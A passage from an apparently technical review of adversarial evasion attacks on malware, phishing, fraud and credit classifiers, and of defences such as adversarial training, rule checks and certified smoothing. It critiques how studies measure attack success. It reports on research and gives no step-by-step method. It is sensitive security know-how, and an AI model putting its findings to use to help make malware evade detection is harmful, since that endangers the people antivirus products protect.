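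Discarding files before an experiment can hide failures. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports that all 6,037 malware files in its dataset worked after alteration. The researchers had excluded more than 90 percent of the original collection as non-functional, so it must have contained over 60,000 files. They don't make clear whether the excluded files had never worked or whether the alteration broke them.

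### URET's test on Windows malware

Eykholt and colleagues tested their toolkit, URET, on a classifier trained with EMBER, a public dataset of features from 1.1 million files. The classifier was 97 percent accurate on unaltered files. They ran the attack on 93 malware files that the classifier had correctly flagged, and 38 of them (41 percent) evaded detection after alteration.

They then submitted the 38 files to a website that checks files with more than 60 antivirus scanners. The average detection rate was 82 percent for the originals and 58 percent for the altered versions. The lowest rate fell from 50 to 6 percent. Eykholt and colleagues interpret the 6 percent as one scanner's detection rate, but no whole number of files out of 38 rounds to 6 percent. The figure might be the share of scanners that flagged one particular file, or the detection rate of a scanner that gave no result for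 some files.

Separate figures for six scanners suggest that the edits can also make a file look more suspicious. For four of them, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100 percent to between 60 and 77 percent. Missing more malware would not lower this share in a scanner that had no false alarms, so these four must have started to flag harmless files, presumably ones that the toolkit had also altered.

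Eykholt and colleagues state that the altered malware remained functional, but they don't describe running it. According to the toolkit's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, its edits for executables are reimplemented from an earlier open project (toolkit A in the table above). The rewrite may have removed that project's faults, so the low counts may not apply to URET, but they are a good reason to run the 38 files. If half of them no longer worked, the attack would have produced 19 usable files from 93, a success rate of about 20 percent.

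### The Android study

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could automatically produce evasive Android malware in large numbers. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones, and used about two thirds of the apps to train two detectors, one standard and one hardened. The attack started from the malicious apps in the remaining third that each detector had caught, which numbered 5,330 for the standard detector and 4,108 for the hardened one.

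Every app altered without a software error evaded its detector. Software errors stopped 10.5 to 26.7 percent of attempts, depending on the detector and on how confidently the attackers wanted it to misclassify the app. Counting these attempts as failures gives success rates of 73.3 to 89.5 percent.

Pierazzi and colleagues exclude the failures from their main results because they come from bugs in a research prototype, not from any theoretical limit on the attack. That makes sense for measuring the detectors' weaknesses, but an attacker using the same software would face the same bugs. The failures would probably matter little to someone with thousands of malicious apps to choose from, since altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Scano and colleagues found broken apps when they retested the attack, and those would matter more.

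### What scanner results say about deployed protection

A drop in average detection affects users unequally. If 60 scanners check a file and detection falls from 82 to 58 percent, 35 of them flag it instead of 49. Only users of the 14 scanners that stopped flagging the file lose protection against it.

Results also depend on which scanners the researchers count. Dautartas and colleagues found that their edits reduced the number of scanners flagging a file by 54.5 percent on average. Kozák and colleagues tested only eight leading products. Their trained attack fooled a public model on 54 percent of files but fooled the eight products only 2.3 percent of the time on average. Random edits fooled the public model less often, at 37 percent, but fooled the products more often, at nearly 12 percent. The trained attack may have learned weaknesses specific to the public model.

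An attack can fool a scanner without fooling a machine-learning model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues describe commercial protection as a series of layers. The first compares a file with patterns from known malware, which takes hundredths of a second. A model then examines the file without running it. If doubt remains, the system runs the file and analyses its behaviour, which often takes several seconds. Human experts usually examine some files too.

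An edit that breaks the match with a stored pattern can get a file past the first layer, regardless of how the model would classify it. This may partly explain why random edits worked against commercial products. But a scanner on a public website may lack some of the later layers that the same company installs on customers' computers, and those layers might still stop the program. A missed detection on the website is therefore weak evidence that the malware would succeed on a customer's computer.

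Companies keep the details of these systems secret, so researchers usually attack a surrogate model first. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues instead built a layered system that they could examine. Attackers who knew more about its components produced files that evaded it more effectively. Secrecy may therefore protect companies somewhat, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring that protection.

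### Whether to release the tools

Pierazzi and colleagues share their code only with academic researchers who request it. Eykholt and colleagues considered keeping their toolkit private but decided to publish it. They argue that malicious actors can develop such tools on their own, and that publication helps researchers study attacks on new kinds of input and build defences.

The disagreement depends largely on how much work a finished tool saves an attacker. Skilled attackers could probably write their own, but a public version might help less skilled ones a great deal. Neither team offers evidence about who uses these tools or whether publishing them has led to attacks.

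In an appendix, Eykholt and colleagues say that they withheld the guide model's code, the malware samples, and the data and classifier for domain names. They describe all of these as proprietary and mention a safety risk only for the malware samples. The component that edits executable files is public. The omissions therefore do more to protect IBM's property than to keep attack methods from criminals. Outsiders also cannot repeat the malware experiment or check whether the 38 altered files ran.

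Restricting access can also prevent researchers from comparing tools. Eykholt and colleagues say they could not compare their toolkit with Pierazzi and colleagues' software because it was private. Despite the limited access, Scano and colleagues independently tested and repaired the Android attack.

Dautartas and colleagues published the features of their malware samples but not the samples, for safety and legal reasons. Anyone can use those features to train and attack a similar classifier, but they can't use them to test whether an altered program runs. Kozák and colleagues published their code but withheld the names of the eight commercial scanners, partly to reduce the risk of misuse.

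Defenders also need examples to test against, but these are scarce. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) notes that security companies usually treat their malware samples as private property. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found no large collection of evasive programs made from real malware and set out to create one. Such a collection would let defenders test a classifier without running any attack software, but any file in it that still worked would be usable malware.

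## Robustness measured with valid inputs only

Counting altered malware that no longer runs, or altered records that could not exist, inflates an attack's success rate. Experimenters can avoid this by counting only valid inputs, but then a weak attack can make a model look robust. If most of the attack's outputs are invalid, few successes remain after experimenters discard them.

Suppose a credit model classifies 100 loans correctly. An attack then changes its answer on 80 of them, but 72 of those 80 altered records are impossible. Counting all 80 as successes gives a robust accuracy of 20 percent. Counting the 72 as failed attempts gives 92 percent, and dropping them from the sample gives 71 percent (20 of the remaining 28). An attacker who looked for valid records from the start might fool the model on 60 loans, in which case robust accuracy would be 40 percent, which differs from all three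 results.

### Attacks that ignore the rules

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy compared neural networks on five tasks: credit scoring, predicting survival in intensive care, and detecting phishing, botnets and malware. They trained more than 200 models from five network designs, with and without synthetic data and adversarial training (training on altered records). Their main attack, CAA, is rule-aware and combines a gradient attack with a genetic search.

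As in their earlier tests of CAA, they attacked only the class that matters most and counted the model as correct if an altered record broke a rule. They also ran an attack that ignores the rules. The table gives the percentage of bad loans and phishing addresses that each model with ordinary training still classified correctly.

| Model | Loans, no attack | Loans, rules ignored | Loans, rules used | Phishing, no attack | Phishing, rules ignored | Phishing, rules used |
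|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

On the loan data, the attack that ignores the rules had no measurable effect on any model, apparently because it found almost no valid records that fooled them. The attack that uses the rules fooled RLN on every loan. On the phishing data, RLN and TabTransformer look like the two strongest models under the attack that ignores the rules, but they are the two weakest under the attack that uses them. Someone who chose a detector by its results under the first attack would pick RLN, which misses 89 percent of phishing addresses when the attacker knows the rules.

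A high score against CAA can also reflect a weak search. On the malware data, no model lost more than two percentage points, and Simonetto and colleagues call all of these models completely robust. But each file has 24,222 features, and the attack used the same number of steps as on the much smaller loan records. Even with that limit, attacking 1,000 files took between 16 and 67 minutes, compared with at most 83 seconds for 1,000 loans. On the botnet data, a search ten times longer reduced one model's accuracy from 94 percent to about zero, so the malware models may also be less robust than they look. Simonetto and colleagues suggest using the malware data to test stronger attacks.

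Measuring only one class is also a problem because a model that flags everything never misses a phishing address. A TabNet model with adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy, 91.8 percent, among the phishing detectors trained without synthetic data, but its accuracy on all addresses is only 70 percent. Half of the addresses are legitimate, so the published figures imply that it wrongly flags about 59 percent of those. An STG model with almost the same robust accuracy, 90.0 percent, classifies 86 percent of all addresses correctly and is clearly the better detector.

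In one extreme case, a botnet detector had a robust accuracy of 100 percent but an overall accuracy of 1.6 percent. Simonetto and colleagues leave it out of their main results, but it would rank first on robust accuracy alone.

### Giving impossible inputs less weight

AURORA, an open-source testing tool by Silva and colleagues, instead keeps impossible records in the results but reduces their influence according to their distance from the originals. This distance is the straight-line distance between the scaled numerical features plus the number of one-hot positions that changed.

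Results keep their full weight until the distance exceeds a threshold, which is the sum of 2 for each categorical field and the absolute median of each numerical feature. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls steadily to one tenth at twice the threshold, then keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Once the distance exceeds the threshold, each violation of the one-hot rules adds a penalty to the distance.

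Researchers tested a decision-tree model that sorts network traffic into normal traffic and three kinds of attack, based on the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the model's classification of 81.8 percent of 1,000 samples. But the altered "State" field, where each position should hold 0 or 1, contained values as high as 247,739. The tool also counted more than 8,000 states across the 1,000 samples, although each sample can have only one.

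When Silva and colleagues repaired the one-hot fields and rounded the byte counts after the attack, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 42.9 percent. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, keeps numbers within ranges seen in the data and swaps in combinations of categories that occur there. It changed 89.2 percent of the model's answers, more than either version of HopSkipJump, and took 0.17 seconds, while each of those versions took more than three minutes. In a second test, A2PM caused the model to classify 623 of 737 malicious samples as normal. Nobody checked whether traffic with the altered values would still do any harm.

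AURORA's final score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the success rate of targeted attacks, the share of answers that changed, and the relative loss of accuracy. The model scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case under attacks adapted to tables, compared with 83 and 73 under the original image attacks. Silva and colleagues present the higher scores as a warning that unsuitable attacks could make a weak model look robust.

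Reducing the weight of impossible records based on their distance from the original is harder to justify than excluding them. Distance is a reasonable guide to how unusual a record is, but not to whether it is possible. A connection with two protocols at once is impossible however close it is to the original. Changing a one-hot protocol field from (0,1,0) to (1,1,0) gives a distance of 1, while a valid switch of category gives 2. Under the published rule, the impossible record is below the threshold and keeps its full weight.

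The weight also applies to all of an attack's results, based on their median distance, so it scales valid and impossible successes equally. For the original version of HopSkipJump, it reduced the 81.8 percent to 0.12 percent, which is almost the same as excluding every success.

The loss of accuracy is not corrected in this way. In the worst case for the image attacks, impossible records account for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost, so they still determine the score. Excluding them would raise the score to almost 100, which would be even more misleading if published alone. A tester would do better to exclude impossible records, state how many the attack produced, and draw no conclusion about the model if nearly all the attack's records were impossible.

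Two other choices affect the result. The threshold was about 4.05 because the model has two categorical fields, so a sample can change both its protocol and its connection state without losing any weight. AURORA also does not check whether the fields agree. For example, a UDP sample marked as a reset connection would pass, even though UDP is a protocol without connections. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies to future research.

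The average score also includes an attack called ZOO, which produced no altered samples that fooled the model. Recalculating the average from the published figures without ZOO lowers it from 65 to about 54, which changes the model's rating from "robust" to "moderately robust".

### Measuring whether a change is noticeable

Simonetto and colleagues limit changes by straight-line distance, partly because nobody had compared the alternatives with human judgement. *TabAttackBench* uses four measures of how noticeable a change is. He and colleagues tested five gradient attacks from image research, and random noise for comparison, against four models on 11 datasets. On each measure, a lower value means a less noticeable change:

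- Proximity is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered record.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that are outliers, using a distance that allows for how features normally vary together.
- Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, so a change to a feature that rarely varies counts for more.

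Three of the attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) change features as much as a fixed limit allows. On census records, almost everything they produced was an outlier. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest change that works, and between 14 and 46 percent of their altered records were outliers. He and colleagues found that DeepFool best combined success with small changes, while C&W often made changes too small to change the model's prediction.

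The comparison depends on the limit, which let the first three attacks move each numerical feature by up to 30 percent of its range. On some of the datasets, the attacks' success rates had already levelled off at limits of 7 or 10 percent, where the changes would have been smaller.

None of the four measures checks whether a record is possible. The census data has eight categorical fields, encoded in 99 one-hot positions. Switching a field to another category changes two positions, so a valid record can differ from its original in at most 16. PGD changed about half of the 99. Most of its altered census records must therefore be impossible, but they still count towards its success rate. DeepFool largely avoided the problem on the neural networks by leaving the categories almost unchanged.

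He and colleagues combine the measures into one score using a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Low values are good here, so one good result can hide deficiencies in the other measures, although the paper says the harmonic mean makes any deficiency show up in the score. An attack that scored 1 on three measures and 0.02 on the fourth would have a harmonic mean of about 0.08, compared with an ordinary average of 0.76. This could happen on their particle-physics data, where sensitivity never exceeded 0.03, even for attacks that usually produced outliers.

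The success rates also need careful reading because the formula, as printed, counts every wrong answer after the attack, including those that were wrong before it. The least accurate model was already wrong on 36 percent of the records.

One of their results shows that a badly tuned attack can easily make a model look robust. Against a network called FTTransformer, BIM's success rate on a breast cancer dataset fell from about 35 percent to almost zero as the permitted change grew. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the model cannot have become harder to fool. The success rate fell because BIM's steps had become too large. With smaller steps and twice as many of them, BIM kept a high success rate at every limit.

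### Staying close to the data

Some attacks try to keep altered records typical of the data during the search. On census records, the autoencoder attack that He, Stevens and colleagues published in 2025 succeeded only 51 percent of the time, but few of its altered records were outliers. If outliers were equally common among successes and failures, about 42 percent of its attempts fooled the model without producing an outlier, compared with only about 21 percent for an ordinary gradient attack, which had a much higher overall success rate. The autoencoder attack may therefore be the greater threat to a lender that checks for unusual applications.

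A record can look typical and still be impossible. An autoencoder might learn that total debt is close to the sum of the individual debts and produce a total of $94,980 for debts that add up to $95,000. An outlier test would probably accept this record.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found 13 studies that rely on a learned model of the data, usually a generative network, to keep records realistic. They cite research in which up to 99 percent of the records from such networks broke known rules. One team added a step that repairs the generated records to obey linear constraints, but most of the generative attacks were still weaker than the best gradient and search attacks.

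### Tests of tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA against TabPFNv2 and TabICL in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). They gave each pretrained model up to 10,000 labelled rows as context, and the attacker could see the context and the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of bad loans, phishing addresses and patient deaths that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

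| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG, so their pretraining evidently gave them little protection against valid changes. However, they generally did at least as well as the other models on unaltered data, by a measure that covers both classes.

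The choice of attack again made a large difference. Against CAA's gradient stage alone, TabICL kept 82.9 percent accuracy on phishing addresses, the highest of any model that Djilani and colleagues tested this way. The genetic search then reduced it to 20.2 percent. Even that figure may overstate TabICL's robustness, because increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations cut both foundation models' accuracy on phishing by more than half.

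An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Loan records altered to fool VIME, one of the conventional networks, reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8 percent, slightly lower than the direct attack did. The direct attack must therefore have missed some valid records that fool TabICL. Transfer worked less well in other cases. For example, phishing records made with VIME left TabPFNv2 with 90 percent accuracy.

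These results cover the versions available in 2025. Nassiri and colleagues later attacked TabPFN-2.5 but didn't check whether the altered inputs were valid, so their results can't show whether the newer version is more robust to valid inputs.

### What published studies check

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers describing 61 attacks and recorded, for each paper, which of eight practical criteria the researchers had built into the attack or measured.

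| Criterion | Papers that considered it |
|---|---|
| Success in fooling the model | 53 |
| Feasibility | 44 |
| Suitable datasets | 30 |
| Performance against a defended model | 19 |
| Computing time or number of queries | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Preserved meaning | 6 |

Judging by titles and abstracts, feasibility was a main focus of 23 papers and plausibility of only one.

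The 44 papers on feasibility differ greatly in what they check. Across the whole review, 38 papers enforce the type or range of individual fields, 33 limit which fields can change, and 28 address dependencies between fields. Only 13 do all three. In three quarters of the papers, an attack could therefore count as successful even if the altered record broke a kind of rule the experimenters had not considered. Some datasets may have no such rules, but the review could not always establish whether that was why a paper omitted a check.

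Thirty-four papers used a norm, such as straight-line distance, as an objective of the attack. Another 12 reported norms without explaining what those norms meant for plausibility. Only one study measured success by its practical effect, in this case how much money a bank would lose.

The review excludes attacks that edit an object before feature extraction, so these counts don't cover attacks on actual domain names or program files. Its search also ended in March 2025, before most of the benchmark results described here.

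Even when two papers check the same rules, their results may not be comparable. The 53 papers used 61 datasets, about half of which appear in only one paper. Public code exists for 21 of the 61 attacks. (One passage in the review gives 21 as the number of attacks without code, but its tables support 21 as the number with code.) Researchers who doubt the success rate of one of the other 40 would have to rebuild the attack before testing its output against stricter rules.

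## Defences built on valid changes

Most models in these benchmarks lost much of their accuracy to attacks that follow the rules of the domain. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data under their original labels. The attack has to run repeatedly during training, because examples that fool an early version of the model may not fool a later one.

Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

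min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *x*′ in *P*(*x*) of *L*(*F*_θ(*x*′), *y*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the numbers that training adjusts, *L* is the loss, *y* is the recorded label, and *P*(*x*) is the set of inputs that an attacker may produce from *x*. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Only *P*(*x*) depends on which changes count as valid. If *P*(*x*) includes feature vectors that no object has, training may reduce accuracy on real inputs to make the model resist impossible ones. If it leaves out changes that attackers can make, the model is not trained against them.

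### Altered objects or altered vectors

Eykholt and colleagues compared the two kinds of training example on their domain-name classifier. They trained one version on feature vectors altered by PGD, the gradient attack from image research, and another on actual names edited with the toolkit. They then attacked all the versions with edited names.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary names | Accuracy under attack |
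|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| On altered feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
| On altered names | 92% | 45% |

Training on vectors raised accuracy under attack by ten points but lowered it by ten on ordinary names. If a share *q* of all names comes from attackers, the standard model's overall accuracy is 92 − 73*q* percent and the vector-trained model's is 82 − 53*q* percent. The vector-trained model is therefore more accurate overall only when *q* exceeds one half, which would be an extraordinary share of hostile traffic. Training on altered names raised accuracy under attack by 26 points with no measured loss on ordinary names, although the classifier still got more than half of the attacked names wrong.

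The comparison favours the altered names, because the same toolkit produced both the training examples and the test attack. Drichel and colleagues found that hardening a domain-name classifier helped most against the attack that most resembled one in its training data, so part of the advantage here may come from that similarity rather than from realism. On the other hand, Eykholt and colleagues chose the training edits with a guide model trained against the original classifier, so the examples may have become weaker as the classifier improved.

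*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, which Dyrmishi presents as the first contribution of a doctoral thesis, tests whether hardening models with unrealistic examples protects them against realistic attacks as well as hardening with realistic examples does. The study covers text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, with five datasets. The results differed between the three tasks. Unrealistic examples worked just as well in some cases and brought only a limited improvement in others. To find out why, the researchers compared how the models represent the two kinds of example internally.

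*From Testing to Defenses*, an online introduction to the study, illustrates the worry with malware, where training on broken files may not prepare a detector for files that still run. Unrealistic examples are attractive because they are fast and easy to make. Training on altered vectors protected only some of Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors against edited files, so it is hard to predict when such examples will be enough. A defender can reasonably start with altered vectors but has to test the resulting detector on real objects.

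### Passing changes through to derived features

Many features in a payment-fraud detector are summaries that fraudsters don't enter directly, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past 24 hours. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) point out that raising this count from 5 to 12 means moving other payments into the same 24 hours, which changes other summaries too. They therefore let the attack change only raw fields (the amount, time, location, network and card) and recalculated the summaries.

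Some summaries can be updated with simple arithmetic. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including 100 in the current payment, cutting that payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder, because each summary then covers a different set of earlier payments, and exact recalculation would slow down training. For busy merchants, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value for the new hour. For summaries of a few payments, they trained a model to predict the new value from the old one and the size of the delay. They dropped the summaries the model predicted badly, which did not noticeably weaken the detector.

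The researchers interviewed fraud experts and then gave each change a cost, on a scale where making every change in full costs 100. Disguising the network costs 3, and switching to a completely different stolen card costs 49. The data contained about 34 million online payments, 1.2 percent of them fraudulent. The researchers used the first ten weeks for training and the last six for testing.

Moderate attacks lowered the unhardened detector's score by about 30 percent, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. The score measures how much fraud the detector catches while flagging at most 1 percent of honest payments. Adversarial training prevented most of the loss from attacks, but it lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4 to 7 percent, with the largest drop for detectors trained against the strongest attacks. An earlier check on validation data had found a drop of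 about 1 percent for one configuration, so a defender should measure the drop again on later data.

Melo and colleagues compared their hardened detectors only with one that had no adversarial training. The experiment therefore shows that training on altered payments helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the recalculation. A comparison with a detector trained on directly altered summaries would have shown this. Computing time is another drawback, since attacks that included changes of time took four times as long to compute.

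### Merging categories that are cheap to swap

Melo and colleagues used decision trees, which are common for tabular data but provide no gradient for an attack to follow during training. Kireev and colleagues, in the work that priced each email provider separately, used a neural network to prepare the data and then trained ordinary trees on it.

The network's training alternates between two steps. One adjusts only the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each category, on attacked records. The other adjusts the rest of the network on unaltered records. Categories that an attacker can exchange cheaply should end up with similar embeddings, so the network gives similar outputs for them. Similar embeddings alone do little to protect a tree, which can separate two numbers however close they are. Kireev and colleagues therefore group embeddings within a certain distance of each other and replace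 each embedding with its group's average. If two email providers fall into one group, the tree treats them identically, and a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them.

They tested this on three balanced datasets and set a budget for the attacker in each. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the change of embeddings.

| Data and attacker's budget | Model | Ordinary records | Attacked records |
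|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 → 81.0 | 48.0 → 81.0 |
| Card payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2 → 79.3 | 53.9 → 78.5 |
| Credit applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3 → 65.8 | 42.8 → 65.8 |
| Credit applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 → 68.1 | 49.2 → 67.5 |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | Random forest | 78.0 → 73.4 | 55.2 → 66.7 |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 → 79.6 | 69.9 → 72.5 |

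The defence is well worth using on the card payments, where the random forest lost 2.6 points on ordinary records and the attack no longer lowered its accuracy. On the credit applications, the models lost about six points, presumably because some of the merged categories had helped identify fraud. On the simulated purchases, LightGBM lost more on ordinary records (3.5 points) than it gained on attacked ones (2.6), and a fourth type of tree model, CatBoost, lost 3.6 points and gained 0.2. A business with few attackers would do better not to use the defence on those two models. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy could cost more than the attacks.

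Training is fast compared with other defences for trees. On the card payment data, training the embeddings took 9.5 minutes and training the trees took a few seconds, while an earlier method that builds robustness into the trees themselves took almost four hours.

### Changing the examples that a foundation model reads

Tabular foundation models take labelled rows as context, so a defender can harden those rows as well as the model's weights. Djilani and colleagues divide the context into five parts. They attack the rows in one part while the model uses the others as context, put the altered rows back with their original labels, and move on to the next part. They repeat this cycle up to 20 times. Each new alteration starts from the original row, so the total change stays within the permitted distance.

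For comparison, they applied ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the weights but not the context. The table gives the percentage of bad loans, phishing addresses and patient deaths that the models still classified correctly when attacked with CAA.

| Model and data | No defence | Hardened weights | Hardened context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
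| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Hardening the context worked much better in every case than hardening the weights, and it took about as long. Overall accuracy on unaltered records fell by 2.1 points for TabICL on the intensive-care data and by about one point or less elsewhere. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on their context than on their weights on a new task.

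The defence's strength depends on the attack used to build it. When Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2's context using only the gradient stage of CAA, the model kept 94.7 percent accuracy on phishing addresses against that stage but only 25.9 percent against the full attack, about the same as with no defence. Anyone who trained and tested with only the gradient stage would have concluded that the defence worked.

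Adversarial training still improved some conventional networks. TabTransformer kept 69.9 percent accuracy on bad loans under the full attack. But the results were erratic, and a TabNet model trained this way no longer recognised any bad loans, even without an attack.

### Rejecting inputs that break known rules

A defender who knows the rules that genuine records obey can also reject any incoming record that breaks them. This requires no retraining, and checking a sum takes almost no time. A lender could go further and compute total debt itself instead of accepting the applicant's figure.

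The benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues indicates roughly what such a check would achieve, because it counts every rule-breaking record as a failed attack. Its RLN phishing detector kept 90 percent accuracy against an attack that ignores the rules but only 11 percent against one that follows them, so a rule check does very little against a careful attacker. How many legitimate records the check rejects depends on where the rules come from. Rules that follow from definitions reject only records that contain mistakes, but the 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from bank data would have rejected 11.7 percent of genuine customers.

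The first layer of an antivirus product works in a similar way, by rejecting files that match known patterns, called signatures. Ponte and colleagues measured how much this layer contributes to a layered malware detector under attack. They used 236 public signatures, after discarding any that flagged a harmless file in the training data. The next layer was a decision-tree model, followed by a neural network that reads a record of what the program does in an emulator (software that imitates a Windows computer).

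The signatures stopped about 75 percent of attacks when the attackers did not know them, and about 25 percent when the attackers knew which patterns to avoid. Part of the higher figure probably arises because the attacks insert pieces of ordinary programs, some of which happen to match a signature.

### What the extra layers cost

The most robust version of the system ran the emulator on every file that the first two layers had not flagged. Harmless files therefore always went through all three layers, and the average file took at least four seconds. Most of the other versions were about ten times faster because they let the decision-tree model clear a file when its confidence was high enough, but this means an attacker only has to get past that one model.

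The trade-off was clearest in the version that was fastest to train, which caught about 96 percent of unaltered malware with a 1 percent false alarm rate. But its behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 emulator records instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers. Even failed attacks slowed the systems down, because the altered files were larger and more of them went to the emulator.

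Ponte and colleagues had no usable tools for disguising a program's behaviour, so none of the attacks in their study did this. They therefore expect their robustness figures to be somewhat optimistic.

### Guarantees from voting

The evidence for all of these defences comes from experiments with particular attacks, whereas certified smoothing provides a proof of robustness. In its randomised form, the detector makes many damaged copies of a file, for example by deleting bytes at random, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

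Suppose that each byte has a 97 percent chance of deletion, and that the detector labels 95 percent of a malicious file's copies "malicious". An attacker replaces ten bytes. A copy has a 0.97¹⁰ chance, or about 74 percent, of losing all ten and so containing no trace of the attack. At most 26 percent of the votes can therefore change, which leaves at least 69 percent for "malicious". With 20 replaced bytes, up to 46 percent of the votes could change and the guarantee fails. The detector can only estimate the true vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

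The de-randomised form gives a deterministic guarantee. It splits the file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and takes the majority label. If it labels 10 of 12 chunks malicious, an attacker who rewrites three chunks still leaves a malicious majority of at least 7 to 5, whatever the new bytes are.

Neither form requires anyone to decide which changes are valid, because the proof covers every change up to a certain size, including those that keep the program working. It does not cover larger changes, and it guarantees only that the detector's answer will stay the same, even if that answer was wrong for the original file.

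In EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues tested four neural networks with and without smoothing, a fifth network only without it, and a decision-tree model that uses features chosen by experts. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on files from the same period as its training data, on files from later years, and under attack. They also gave each a speed score of *e*^(−*t*), where *t* is the average number of seconds per file, so readers can calculate the time from the score. The table shows the decision-tree model and two of the networks.

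| Detector | Same period | Later years | Under attack | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with expert features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDNN, no smoothing | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDNN, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDNN, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv, no smoothing | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
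| MalConv, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

Smoothing made both of these networks less robust, probably because the strongest attacks add up to several megabytes of material from harmless programs. Many of the chunks then contain only that material and count as votes for "harmless". This doesn't contradict the proofs, which cover only much smaller changes. Ponte and colleagues did not measure how many files the guarantees cover, because doing so for the random-deletion method would have taken about 4,000 copies of each file.

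The comparison, if anything, favoured the smoothed detectors, because they faced only files that had been altered to fool other models. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time. Smoothing helped two of the weaker networks. With fixed-size chunks, the score of one rose from 0.01 to 0.19 under attack. BBDNN may have scored highly without smoothing partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, which leaves out most of the added material.

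Without any special defence, the decision trees came first overall and in every category except speed. They learned from features that describe a program's structure and imports, and training took four minutes once those features were ready. For Windows malware, the choice of features seems to matter at least as much as smoothing.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

EXE-Bench leaves out adversarial training because it takes too much computation. The fastest published method for networks that read raw bytes needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files. Adversarial training takes much less computation for a small model that uses extracted features, so *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) was able to repeat it.

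Researchers trained a separate random forest for each of three malware families and attacked it with a tool that edits real program files. One defence retrained the forest once on the files that had evaded it. The other repeated the attack and retraining, each time adding the files that evaded the latest forest to all the earlier ones in the training data, until the attack found almost no new ones.

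| Malware family | Evasion, no defence | After one retraining | After repeated rounds | Ordinary accuracy, before and after all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 90% → 98% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 98% → 100% |

A single retraining was nearly enough to stop the attack on Mokes but did almost nothing against DCRat. The attack produced 155 evasive DCRat files in each of three successive rounds before it stopped succeeding, so the first retraining had taught the forest to recognise one method of evasion and left others open. This is a strong argument for attacking a model again after hardening it. Many published defences stop after one round, which can leave a model with little protection.

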